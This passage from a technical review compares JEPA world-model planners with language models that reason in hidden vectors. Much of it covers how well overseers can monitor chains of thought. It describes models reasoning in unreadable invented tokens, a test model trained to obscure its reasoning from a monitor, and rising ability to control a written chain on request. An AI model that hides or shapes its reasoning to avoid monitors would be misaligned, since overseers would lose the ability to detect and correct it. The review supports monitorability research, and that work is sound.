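*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a planner that produces its own sub-goals. It has two predictors that share one latent space. The low-level predictor works like V-JEPA 2-AC's, predicting the effect of one small action at a time. The high-level predictor starts from one waypoint and predicts a much later one. It also takes as input a "macro-action", l, which is a short vector that another network makes by compressing all the small actions between the two waypoints. On the Franka arm, a macro-action has four numbers.

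The planner first searches for the H macro-actions that minimise

‖z_g − F₂(l₁, …, l_H; z)‖₁

where F₂ is the high-level predictor. It takes the first latent along that rollout, z̃₁, as its sub-goal. It then searches for h ordinary actions that minimise

‖z̃₁ − F₁(a₁, …, a_h; z)‖₁

where F₁ is the low-level predictor. Both searches use the cross-entropy method, and the robot replans after every step. In the cup example, the high-level rollout can end with the cup on the right even though its first waypoint has the arm on the left. The low-level search then has a nearby target and can afford to be greedy.

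The longer jumps also limit how much error builds up. To predict two seconds ahead, the low-level predictor needs up to 16 steps, while the high-level predictor needs one. The low-level predictor was more accurate for predictions up to about one second ahead, and the high-level predictor was more accurate from about one and a half seconds.

The researchers gave the robot a single goal image and compared the two-level planner with a one-level planner that used the same architecture and training data for its small steps. They ran 50 pick-and-place trials for each object and 35 trials of opening and closing drawers.

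| Task | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up and place a cup | 0% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a box | 0% | 60% |
| Open or close a drawer | 30% | 70% |

Given the 0% result, the hand-made sub-goals evidently supplied much of the plan when V-JEPA 2-AC achieved 80% with the cup. The two-level planner also did better than π0.5, a model that follows text instructions and had far more training data. π0.5 placed the cup in 68% of trials, nearly the same as the planner, but the box in only 36%. In simulation, adding the second level to DINO-WM raised its success rate from 17% to 61% on a task that required moving a T-shaped block to a position 75 time steps away. Most failures on the real robot were near misses or errors in judging depth, which suggests that the coarse sub-goals leave out detail that the low-level search needs.

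The two-level planner succeeds without the three pictures from a person, but its plan is harder for an overseer to read. Anybody can read those pictures as an outline of the plan. The planner replaces them with latents that nobody sees unless someone decodes them, which the researchers did only for illustration. Its high-level actions are also harder to read. An ordinary action is a movement in centimetres, but the four numbers of a macro-action have no units and get their meaning entirely from training. A complete log of a decision would have to include this second, high-level search, which settles the order of events.

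### RoboJEPA

Zholus and colleagues also plan towards a single goal image, but they use one level, longer rollouts and a much larger predictor. Their model, RoboJEPA, keeps the basic design of V-JEPA 2-AC, including the frozen encoder, the L1 energy and the cross-entropy method. Its training data come from 23 public datasets covering 12 robot platforms, with 15,022 hours of video and 6,692 hours of recorded action. The researchers trained predictors of eight sizes, from 22 million to 8 billion parameters.

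They began with V-JEPA 2's encoder, but large predictors trained on its latents often collapsed, so they switched to V-JEPA 2.1. They suspect that it worked better because its latents hold more spatial detail. Probes on these latents estimate depth with about half the error of probes on V-JEPA 2's, although the newer encoder scores lower on a test of intuitive physics (58.8% against 66.0%). Terver and colleagues' result with DINO encoders also suggests that planners benefit most from latents that record exactly where things are.

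The main result is a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from the computation spent on training it. Let C be the number of arithmetic operations in training, and L the average error of the predicted latents over a nine-step rollout in unfamiliar scenes. The law is

L(C) = L₀ + A · C^(α − γ ln C)

where L₀ is a floor that extra computation cannot lower, and A, α and γ are fitted constants. In an ordinary power law the exponent is fixed. Here it falls as C grows, so the error above the floor shrinks faster and faster. With the constants for Droid, going from 10²⁰ to 10²² operations cuts that part of the error to just under a quarter. Zholus and colleagues fitted the law to models of up to 2 billion parameters and used it to forecast the errors of the 4-billion and 8-billion ones. On Droid the forecasts were off by 0.0006 on average, where an ordinary power law was off by 0.002.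 The floor is about 0.2, and the largest models are already close to it, so the researchers expect more varied data to help more than extra parameters.

Lower prediction error generally went with better planning. In simulated kitchens, models gained skills one after another as training computation grew. They could steer the gripper from about 10²⁰ operations, carry an object from about 3 × 10²⁰, steer around an obstacle from about 10²¹, and push an object towards a target from about 10²². On the obstacle task, performance improved consistently with computation only after the researchers lengthened the training rollouts from two steps to ten. Before that, small models often beat larger ones.

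On a real Franka arm, RoboJEPA predicts five steps ahead and carries out two actions before it replans. The search tests 4,096 candidates in each of 10 rounds, or 15 rounds for the first plan of an episode. With two camera views, each predicted step contains nearly a million numbers, so a ten-round search produces about 200 billion, roughly 70 times as many as V-JEPA 2-AC. The search runs in parallel on many processors and produces a plan within several seconds. The predictor uses both the left-hand and wrist cameras, but only a mismatch with the goal in the left-hand view adds to the energy.

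The goal image still takes some preparation. The researchers moved the arm through a set motion, placed the object in its gripper by hand and took the picture. They then ran 30 episodes for each task and model size.

| Parameters | Grasp | Lift and hold | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 million | 30% | 2% | 17% |
| 100 million | 27% | 20% | 10% |
| 300 million | 37% | 18% | 17% |
| 1 billion | 50% | 24% | 10% |
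| 2 billion | 43% | 40% | 31% |
| 4 billion | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| 8 billion | 67% | 50% | 27% |

Larger models are clearly better at grasping and lifting. The evidence is thin for pick-and-place, where the smallest and largest models differ by about three episodes out of 30. (Some of the lifting rates, such as 2%, fit 50 episodes better than 30.) Two models that follow text instructions did better at pick-and-place, π0.5 with 53% and π0-FAST with 40%, but worse at the other tasks, and π0.5 never completed a lift. Zholus and colleagues treat these figures as context, because the models differ in training and in how people give them goals.

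The arm's movement also changed with model size. Small models often approached an object smoothly, but they rarely recovered from a bad approach angle, and many accidentally opened the gripper and dropped the object. Only models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed until the task was done.

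## How does a language model reason without writing its steps down?

RoboJEPA never writes out a plan. Language models normally do, but two designs make this less necessary. A continuous-thought model can reason without writing any steps down. A recurrent-depth model still writes, but can do more computation between one word and the next. Of the two, only recurrent depth has reportedly been used in a leading commercial model.

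### Coconut

An ordinary language model looks up a vector for each token, called the token's embedding, and passes it through the layers. The top layer outputs a vector called the last hidden state, h. The model uses h to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks a token and uses that token's embedding as the next input.

Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", skips the picking and the lookup. Write F for the whole stack of layers and e(x) for the embedding of token x, and suppose the question has n tokens. The model computes:

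- hₙ = F(e(x₁), …, e(xₙ)), the last hidden state after the question
- hₙ₊₁ = F(e(x₁), …, e(xₙ), hₙ), the state after it has taken in one continuous thought
- hₙ₊₂ = F(e(x₁), …, e(xₙ), hₙ, hₙ₊₁), the state after two

In general, hₜ₊₁ = F(e(x₁), …, e(xₙ), hₙ, …, hₜ). After a set number of these steps, the model goes back to picking tokens and writes its answer.

Picking a token discards most of what the vector h contains. One choice among 100,000 tokens conveys at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 1,000 numbers stored at 16 bits each can hold 16,000 bits. A model won't use all of that capacity, but it could, for instance, keep several possible next steps open, whereas writing a word would commit it to one.

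A model trained only on text has never received its own hidden state as input, so it has to learn to use one. Hao and colleagues start from problems with written solutions and replace the written steps with vectors in stages. For 17 × 24 + 9, with one vector for each step, the stages would be:

| Stage | What follows the question |
|---|---|
| 0 | "17 × 24 = 408", "408 + 9 = 417", the answer |
| 1 | a vector, "408 + 9 = 417", the answer |
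| 2 | a vector, a vector, the answer |

Training scores the model only on the text that remains. At stage 1 it adjusts the weights to make "408 + 9 = 417" more probable after the vector, so the vector has to supply something the model can use in place of the written 408. At stage 2 training scores only the answer. The model may still use the first vector for the product, but it could also divide the calculation between the two vectors differently and be rewarded just as much.

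### CODI

CODI reaches a similar result without the stages. One network plays two roles during training. As the teacher, it reads a question, writes out the steps and answers. As the student, it reads the same question, passes itself a few vectors and answers. In simplified form, training minimises

L = L_teacher + L_student + γ · ‖h_teacher − h_student‖₁

The first two terms are the usual penalties for giving a low probability to the correct text. The third compares the hidden states of the two runs at the token just before the answer, and γ sets its weight. Training treats the teacher's state as a fixed target, much as JEPA training does with the latent of a hidden patch. The student therefore learns to reach the state that written reasoning would have produced.

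The comparison covers only the end of the reasoning, so the student can get there in its own way. Neither method therefore guarantees that the third vector represents the third written step. Interpretability researchers have studied both Coconut and CODI to find out what the vectors contain.

Both are research models, and written reasoning still has an advantage over them. Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) say in *Thinking Without Words* that methods based on continuous vectors use fewer steps than a written chain of thought but perform worse. This gives developers a reason besides safety to keep the written reasoning.

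Ramji and colleagues propose a method that narrows the gap and shows that a model can still reason in tokens when people can't read the reasoning. They add new tokens to a model's vocabulary, with labels such as C, AE and F and no initial meaning. During training, the model sees a question, a written solution, a string of the new tokens and the answer. A mask prevents the model from using the written solution directly when it predicts the answer, so any useful information from the solution has to pass through the positions of the new tokens. They then remove the written solutions, train the model to produce the strings from the question alone, and refine those strings with reinforcement learning. The resulting model used up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens than one that reasoned in English, with comparable results on mathematics, instruction following and questions that require several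 facts.

An overseer could log every one of those tokens and still not know what the model was working out, because the model comes with no dictionary of their meanings. Somebody might learn to translate them, since a few tokens occur very often and most occur rarely, roughly as words do in natural language.

### Recurrent depth

A recurrent-depth model keeps its English. Geiping and colleagues divide the layers into three groups: a prelude that reads the input, a block that the model runs repeatedly, and a coda that produces the next word. For each token the model computes:

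- e = prelude(x), a vector for the input
- s₀ = random numbers, a starting state
- sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i from 1 to r, where R is the repeated block
- the probabilities for the next word = coda(sᵣ)

The block R uses the same weights on every pass, and it receives the embedded input e each time so that the input doesn't fade. Geiping and colleagues' model has only eight layers: two in the prelude, four in the block and two in the coda. With 32 loops, the signal passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers before the model chooses a word.

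The loop ends there, and the model starts again from random numbers for the next word. Its only new input from the top of the stack is the word it has just produced, though like any transformer it can also use its earlier internal calculations. In Coconut, the vector itself becomes the next input, and this can repeat for as many steps as the designer allows.

Developers have a commercial reason to use loops, because a model that reuses its layers can perform like a larger one while storing fewer weights, which makes it cheaper to run. Loops also let developers change a model's depth after training. An ordinary transformer's depth is fixed before training starts, but Geiping and colleagues trained their model with an average of 32 loops and could then run it with 64.

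### Serial depth

These designs differ most in serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of operations between one readable output and the next, where each operation needs the result of the one before. A wider network can do more operations at once, but its serial depth is no greater.

A looped version of a 100-layer model might run the middle 80 layers twice, for a total depth of 180 layers. A continuous-thought version might feed ten vectors back into itself before it answers.

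| Design | Layers in series between readable outputs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 100 |
| Recurrent depth, two loops | 10 + 2 × 80 + 10 = 180 |
| Continuous thought, ten vectors | 11 × 100 = 1,100 |

The last figure counts one pass for the question and one for each vector. Each further vector adds 100 layers, so a hundred vectors would bring the total to 10,100. The invented tokens of Ramji and colleagues would give the same totals if nobody can read them, because an unreadable output doesn't interrupt the run.

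A looped model with enough loops could match any of these numbers. The name of a design therefore matters less to an overseer than the depth at which a developer runs it. Two passes through 50 layers have the same serial depth as one pass through 100, and there is no obvious reason they would be harder to monitor.

### GPT-6 Astra

Public debate about serial depth began on 1 September 2026, when *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its new model, Astra, citing an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes the reaction among safety researchers, who use "neuralese" for reasoning that a model carries out in a form people cannot reliably understand. Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent safety researcher, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development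 for AI security/safety to date", and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project swore in response.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company cares deeply about monitoring the chain of thought and that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that the model uses recurrence. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him back to that reply.

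If the figure is right, the most alarming reading of the report is wrong. GPT-4 dates from 2023, before reasoning models, and could work out little in a single pass. A model with at most twice its depth still has to write down the intermediate results of a long calculation. In the table above, Astra would be near the looped model with 180 layers and far from the continuous-thought model with 1,100. But OpenAI has not published how many layers GPT-4 has or how many loops Astra uses, so outsiders can't check the comparison or calculate Astra's absolute depth from it.

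Some critics objected to even a small step because they wanted a norm that no company should trade any monitorability for performance. Others worried that a company under competitive pressure could later raise the number of loops with little new training. It is uncertain whether that would be worthwhile. The larger publicly described looped models use few loops: Ouro, from 2025, uses four, and Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model from July 2026, uses two.

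Pachocki was a co-author of the 2025 paper in which Korbak and colleagues urged developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Korbak and colleagues also asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and that the EU's code of practice for AI developers turns such a report into a filing to the EU's AI Office.

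OpenAI confirmed in its system card, the safety report it published with GPT-6 Astra, that monitorability fell. On the company's standard tests, Astra's chain of thought contained less evidence of misbehaviour than earlier models' did. OpenAI wrote that if further declines of this size occurred, it would probably soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misaligned behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested Astra before release, found it by far the best OpenAI model at mathematics without a chain of thought, though some of the test problems may have been in its training data.

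The card also gives reasons not to treat Astra as a continuous-thought model. When a task was hard enough to require written reasoning, OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide that reasoning inside innocent-looking text. The monitors that OpenAI uses in practice read the model's actions as well as its chain of thought, so they still have some evidence when the chain is less informative. These results apply only to the tasks that OpenAI tried.

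### Why monitorability can fall without a change of architecture

OpenAI attributed the decline to Astra's greater general ability and not to recurrent depth. In Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, an essay from 6 September, he gives three causes, none of them architectural:

- Models now reason while they talk to people, use tools and work with other AI systems. Developers have to supervise much of that communication, which makes it harder to keep training pressure away from the reasoning.
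- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at manipulating it.
- Better pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, makes models much more capable even when they write no reasoning at all.

The last cause shows why serial depth is an incomplete measure. Depth limits how many steps a model can take in a row before it writes something, but it doesn't measure how much the model accomplishes in each step. Two models with 100 layers can therefore differ greatly in what they work out in one pass. This makes Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 reassuring about the architecture, but much less reassuring about Astra itself.

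Nine months earlier, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) had reported more encouraging evidence. It introduced 13 tests in 24 simulated settings and found most leading reasoning models fairly easy to monitor. In some of these tests, the researchers change a model's surroundings, for example by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the chain of thought why the model's behaviour changed. Reading the chain nearly always worked much better than reading only actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor, and two large reinforcement-learning runs did not make models materially harder to monitor.

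One experiment in that study had already suggested that pretraining could be a risk to monitorability. The researchers trained a family of models whose pretraining computation varied a hundredfold, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning in mathematics, science and coding. A small model that reasoned at length could nearly match the ability of a large model that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. A developer could therefore make a model easier to monitor by using more computation and accepting a slight loss of ability, a trade-off OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". The size of this tax is uncertain because the researchers trained each model only once and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend.

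A later study, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), came out on 10 November. Pachocki is one of its authors. It examines pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text that other models have generated, and it tracks two stand-ins for monitorability:

- **No-CoT capability** is what a model can do without a chain of thought. As it rises, more tasks fall within the range where the model doesn't need to write anything down.
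- **CoT controllability** is how well a model can follow instructions about how to write its chain of thought. A model that can shape its chain on request might also be able to shape it for a reader.

The case for monitoring a model's chain of thought (CoT) has two parts. No-CoT capability, or how well the model performs without writing out its steps, bears on whether the reasoning has to pass through the text. Controllability bears on whether the text is a natural by-product of the reasoning or something the model can adjust.

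The study found that better pretraining and some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. The finding on architecture is consistent with the company's account of Astra, because an architectural change can weaken monitorability in general and still explain little of the decline in one model that uses it sparingly. The finding also supports the critics' view that more loops would make monitoring harder.

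Models have quickly become better at controlling their chains of thought on request. In March 2026, OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models and found that they followed instructions about their chains between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. The models often noted in the chain that they were failing to comply, but still didn't correct it. OpenAI considered the low rates good news, because a model that can't control its reasoning on request may not be able to disguise it either. By September, according to the system card, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time on chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before it, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

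This also qualifies the earlier result on reinforcement learning. The 2025 study measured whether monitors caught particular kinds of behaviour, and found no harm at the scale then in use. The November study measured an ability that a model could have without using it, so reinforcement learning can increase that ability before monitors begin to miss things.

### Perplexity and unwritten reasoning

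The study measures the quality of pretraining by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token of a text it hasn't seen. If a text has N tokens and the model gives the k-th token the probability pₖ, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pₖ)

A model that gives each token that actually comes next a probability of ¼ has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. If the probability is ½ instead, the perplexity is 2, and a lower perplexity means better predictions.

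Predicting text can teach a model to reason silently, plausibly because people leave out most of their own steps when they write. If a page has "17 × 24 + 9 = 417" without showing the steps, a model can predict the 417 reliably only if it calculates or recalls the answer by its last layer. Text is full of conclusions given without their reasoning, and a model that predicts them better has probably learned to do more of that reasoning in one pass through its layers.

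*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 5 December 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity after pretraining can consistently do more without a chain of thought (CoT) once fully trained. Draganover asks every leading lab to publish its models' perplexities beside their no-CoT time horizons. A no-CoT time horizon is the length of task a model can complete without written reasoning, measured by how long the task would take a person. OpenAI has already published the relationship between the two measures.

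The strong correlation across generations of models could have other explanations, since newer models also differ in size, data and later training. draganover also argues that architectural changes such as loops can add to the effect. But the result is consistent with OpenAI's November study and with the cause Pachocki named in September, and the likely mechanism is so simple that a coincidence would be surprising.

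The fall in monitorability also coincides with an improvement in perplexity, which doesn't depend on written reasoning. OpenAI published its models' perplexities in November 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that they differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. Progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to models that reason in writing, so much of the new ability passed through text that a monitor could read. Perplexity began to improve again with GPT-5.3 and had fallen a long way by GPT-6.2.

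Perplexity covers only pretraining, and it varies with the test text and with how a model divides words into tokens, so scores from different companies aren't directly comparable. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve could be an artefact of measurement, though he doubts it himself. Pachocki has proposed perplexity as a basis for safety standards shared by developers. If the link between perplexity and unwritten reasoning holds, such standards would also roughly track how much a model can do without a readable chain of thought.

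AISI has found a similar decline in its pre-release tests of leading models. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

Training may be able to reverse part of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output, as measured by mutual information (how much knowing the chain reduces uncertainty about the output). The reward involves no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. They tried it on three models whose chains had become less monitorable, one through compression of the chain,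 one through training that taught it to obscure its reasoning from a monitor, and one through further training on artificial documents. Monitorability improved in all three. In models with undamaged chains, unsafe responses became easier to predict from the chain.

These were test models, and a developer would still have to show that the method works at Astra's scale. The method also needs a written chain to improve. Astra still produces one, but a fully trained Coconut model gives an overseer only vectors and an answer.

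## What do the two designs share, and where do they differ?

A JEPA planner also leaves an overseer with vectors, though it ends in a movement and not an answer. The loops that produce the vectors look much alike:

- JEPA planner: ẑₖ₊₁ = P(ẑₖ, aₖ), where P is the predictor and aₖ an action
- Continuous-thought model: hₜ₊₁ = F(x, h₁, …, hₜ), where F is the stack of layers, x the question and h₁ the first continuous thought

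Both networks take their own output back as input, and neither produces a word or a picture on the way.

### The case for equal opacity

One argument that the two designs are equally opaque is that both run a whole network repeatedly before producing anything readable. A five-step rollout takes five passes through the predictor, and five continuous thoughts take five passes through the language model. Training doesn't reward either kind of vector for having parts that people can name. A decoder might not help, because a network that has learned to draw kitchens can draw a convincing one even when it doesn't match what the latent encodes.

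Research on MuZero, an older game-playing planner, supports the argument. MuZero predicts the latent that would follow each possible move and searches through the results. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, call this planning opaque, although the moves have names and the search is explicit. To study it, they added two training objectives, reconstructing the board or screen from the latent and keeping predicted latents consistent with encodings of what really happened.

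Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Simulation*, make a similar complaint about JEPAs. They surveyed 200 works to see how close world models come to replacing traditional simulators, which can report where every object is at any moment. Only six of the 163 papers that built a world model let users query such facts while the model ran. None of the five JEPA papers in the survey treated reporting states as a main topic. They write that a JEPA's latents are "opaque to non-learning downstream consumers".

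A non-learning consumer is a hand-written program, such as one that stops the arm when the gripper comes within 5 cm of a person. It needs a distance in centimetres and cannot use 360,000 unlabelled numbers. It could not use Coconut's vectors either, so the remark applies to both designs. But probes and decoders are learned, and the remark does not address how well they work. How well they do may depend on what training makes the vectors match, how the steps relate to time, where actions enter, and where the goal enters.

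### Vectors that have to match an observation

A JEPA planner's predicted latent has to match the encoding of the observation that followed the action, as *ActField* (2026) explains. A continuous thought has no such target. In Coconut, the training signal comes from the text after the continuous thoughts, while in CODI it comes from the answer and from the teacher's hidden state at a single token.

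An inspector can use the match in two ways. The encoder turns any ordinary video frame into a latent, so the inspector can produce as many picture-latent pairs as a decoder or probe needs for training. After the robot moves, the inspector can also encode the new frame and measure the prediction's error. When a language model works out 17 × 24 + 9 in latent vectors, no camera can record the intermediate state, so an inspector who labels the first vector "408" can't check the label in the same way.

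The parallel with MuZero is weaker because MuZero lacks this advantage. According to *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026), MuZero's latents don't have to preserve the observation, only to predict quantities that matter for planning, such as the reward. The consistency objective that Guei and colleagues had to add is close to what a JEPA already trains on.

This advantage shrinks while the planner is running, however. Only the action the robot carries out produces a real frame to compare with the prediction, so the thousands of rejected candidates go unchecked. Predicted latents can also drift from anything the encoder would produce, and optimisation can make this worse. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) replaces the search with a network that proposes plans, and warns that a proposer trained only to lower the predicted cost can exploit inputs unlike the predictor's training data. A search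 over 8,000 candidates probably has a milder form of this problem, since a candidate can win because the predictor is wrong about it. The winning rollout, which an inspector most wants to decode, may therefore be less reliable than a typical one.

### Steps that follow the clock

V-JEPA 2-AC learned from video at four frames per second, so each step of a rollout represents a quarter of a second. In a rollout of several steps, an inspector can check whether the gripper closes before or after it reaches the cup, and compare the forecast with a recording of what happened. Continuous thoughts are also ordered, but nothing outside the model determines what the third one should represent, so an inspector would have to work that out separately for each model.

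Each of the predictor's output latents corresponds to a moment in the scene, but the many layers that compute it do not. This correspondence is also of little use when a planner looks only one step ahead, as V-JEPA 2-AC does.

Planning on several timescales would make the link between planning steps and moments in time less direct. LeCun's proposal includes a Hierarchical JEPA, which *VJEPA* (2026) describes as learning to predict at several levels and timescales. An inspector still knows which moment each waypoint belongs to if the designers fix the intervals between waypoints, but would have to infer the intervals if the model could set them itself.

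### Actions that people can read

The predictor takes the action as a separate input, so an inspector can read a plan in centimetres without decoding any latent. The inspector can also replace "4 cm to the left" with "4 cm to the right", run the predictor again and compare the two forecasts. Only the action has changed, so any difference between the forecasts comes from it. A continuous-thought model has no comparable input. Changing a word of the question may change the task itself, and changing a vector meaningfully requires knowing what its numbers represent.

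Developers have a practical reason to give up readable actions, because most video comes without a record of them. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) describes a model that infers a code for the action from the video alone. The people, animals and machines in such videos have different kinds of bodies, and the codes mostly came to describe changes at particular places in the picture. Nobody could read a plan made of these codes directly. The researchers also trained a controller that translates known actions into codes, and with it their model planned about as well as models trained on labelled actions. An inspector can then read the actions again, but only for a robot whose actions already have labels.

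*Skill-JEPA* (2026) also plans over learned codes, each standing for a short sequence of actions, and reaches more distant goals than the same planner does with raw actions. A decoder then turns the codes back into actions. Because the robot executes these actions, the decoder's output is guaranteed to match the movement, which is true of few other readouts.

### A goal that the predictor never receives

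The formula for a JEPA rollout does not include the goal. Given the same frame and sequence of actions, V-JEPA 2-AC predicts the same latents whether the goal image shows the cup on the left or on the right. An inspector can therefore score stored rollouts against a different goal without running the predictor again. The scoring rule can also change without changing the rollout. *UniJEPA* (2026) adds up the squared distance to the goal at every step, while V-JEPA 2-AC measures the distance only at the last step.

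In a continuous-thought model, every vector depends on the input x, which contains the task. One vector may mix facts from the question, partial results and a bias towards some answer, and no formula separates them.

Two lines of work bring the goal back into the learned part of a JEPA planner. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) trains the latent space so that the distance to the goal approximates a value function, which estimates how much effort the goal still requires. In the example of the cup that has to end up on the right, an arm that has gone left to fetch it could then count as closer to the goal than one that has gone right without it. That would help a greedy planner, but an inspector could no longer assume that a short distance means a similar picture. *LeWAM* (2026) trains a single predictor both to predict the effects of actions and to serve as the policy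 that proposes them, so both kinds of training shape the same latents.

### Systems that combine the two designs

Several recent systems bring JEPA training into language models. The mildest combination comes from Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2025), in *LLM-JEPA*. They use pairs of texts with the same meaning, such as a description of a search pattern and the code for it, and add a term to the usual loss:

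L = L_LLM + λ · d(Pred(Enc(text)), Enc(code))

L_LLM is the ordinary penalty for mispredicting tokens. Enc is the model's last hidden state for a passage, d is a distance based on cosine similarity, and Pred is the same network run over a few extra tokens. The extra term raised accuracy from 54.4% to 60.6% when Huang and colleagues trained a model from random weights to turn descriptions into search patterns, but it took about three times the computation. After training, the model writes tokens like any other language model and has no latent loop, so the method doesn't change whether an overseer has a chain of thought to read.

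Two successors change only the training. *ER-JEPA* (Pu, Fan and Lian, 2026) adds a memory of earlier training pairs. *DLLM-JEPA* adapts the loss to language models that fill in masked text and needs a third less training computation than LLM-JEPA.

*VL-JEPA* (Chen, Shukor and colleagues, 2025) answers questions about video. A predictor takes the latents of a frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder and a written question, and outputs a vector of 1,536 numbers in a single pass. Training moves this vector towards the embedding of the correct written answer and away from those of other answers. A text decoder, which plays no part in the main training, turns the vector into text when needed. In a comparison using the same data and video encoder, VL-JEPA scored 14.8 on a measure of caption quality, against 7.1 for a model that predicts tokens, and had half as many trainable parameters.

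A monitor can read the predictor's output continuously with little computation. Chen and colleagues grouped similar embeddings along 218 long videos and decoded one point in each group. Decoding every 2.85 seconds in this way gave captions as good as decoding at fixed one-second intervals. But the embedding of a sentence can lose distinctions that matter. Chen and colleagues also tested whether the embeddings of two descriptions with the same meaning were closer to each other than to that of an altered description. The pretrained model passed 90.1% of the time when the alteration replaced an object, but only 42.0% when it swapped two objects, so a monitor could confuse a cup on a plate with a plate on a cup.

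*JEPA-Reasoner* (Liu, Chen and Woodruff, 2025) comes closer to continuous thought. It trains a language model to predict the embedding of the next token, using targets from a slow-moving average of the model's own embedding layer. The model feeds each prediction back in as input until it has completed a chain of vectors, and then a second network, the Talker, turns the chain into text. The two networks have 0.9 billion parameters in total. Given eight worked examples, they solved 51.9% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 20.8% for an ordinary transformer trained on the same data.

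The Talker depends on the vectors. When Liu and colleagues gave it the opening words of a passage about Francis Bacon with the vectors of a passage about Jean-Paul Sartre, it soon switched to Sartre. The vectors don't depend on the text, because each is computed only from the previous one, rₜ = f(rₜ₋₁). A mistake by the Talker therefore can't spread into the reasoning, which Liu and colleagues count as an advantage. It also means that the text no longer serves as working memory, so an overseer can't change the reasoning by altering the text.

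The Talker's text can also leave out information. In a test on finding routes through a tree, the vector for a step often lay near a blend of the correct branch and its sibling, but the text named only the correct branch. That branch had the larger share of the blend 99.89% of the time.

Three systems from late 2026 train continuous thoughts to match their own targets. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents one of them, JELAR, which answers questions about sound after 20 continuous thoughts. During training, a helper network that is given the right answer picks out relevant parts of a JEPA's encoding of the recording and turns them into targets. JELAR scored 52.8% on a test of multi-step listening. The same model scored 43.7% when trained on written reasoning, and 47.6% when the targets contained no sound. Because the targets mix the recording with the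 answer, an inspector couldn't reproduce them from the recording alone.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-JEPA*, come nearest to directly testing whether giving continuous thoughts a prediction target makes them more readable. They took a Coconut model for chemistry with up to six continuous thoughts and trained the last one to predict encodings of the rest of the written solution and of the molecule it leads to. They used a linear probe to recover the molecule's encoding from the thoughts. With this training, the similarity between the recovered and correct encodings rose from 0.186 to 0.397, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some gain is unsurprising, because training rewards nearly the same thing. But when the molecule was the only target, distances between thoughts also agreed better with a standard chemical fingerprint that was not used in training.

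*StepJEPA* (Elshabrawy, Utiyama and Aji, 2026), published on 1 December, supplies a target for every step. Its model encodes each step of a written solution as two or three vectors and learns to predict the next step's vectors from the problem and the earlier steps. The same network can decode the vectors into text, and it reproduced the exact wording of written steps from their encodings 97% to 100% of the time. A 124-million-parameter model scored 45.0% on school mathematics, slightly above the 43.1% it scored with a written chain of thought.

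When Elshabrawy and colleagues shuffled the predicted vectors or set them to zero, accuracy fell to chance or close to zero on every benchmark. The answer therefore depends on the vectors, though not necessarily on the part that the decoder prints. The decoder is also trained to turn a predicted vector into the reference step, so it might print 408 even when the vector encodes something slightly different.

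Removing only the JEPA loss cut accuracy from 60.2% to 27.0% on arithmetic problems longer than any in training. On a deduction task, a model trained without that loss still scored 82.3% when its vectors were shuffled, which suggests that it took a shortcut from the problem's wording. The loss seems to have made the vectors easier to read and more important to the answer. However, these models are small, and their training requires solutions already divided into steps.

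| System | What the latent has to match | What the steps follow | Readable actions | Goal outside the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-JEPA | code with the same meaning | no latent steps | no | no |
| VL-JEPA | the written answer | a single step | no | partly |
| JEPA-Reasoner | the next token | the order of the text | no | no |
| JELAR | sounds selected using the answer | nothing fixed | no | no |
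| Latent-JEPA | the rest of the solution and the molecule, for the last thought only | nothing fixed | no | no |
| StepJEPA | the next written step | the order of the solution | no | no |

VL-JEPA is marked "partly" because the rule it can use to choose among candidate answers, their distance to the predicted embedding, sits outside the predictor, but the predictor takes the question as input. All six systems keep some form of the target, and none has readable actions, so they provide evidence about the target and hardly any about the other three differences.

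### What the comparison predicts

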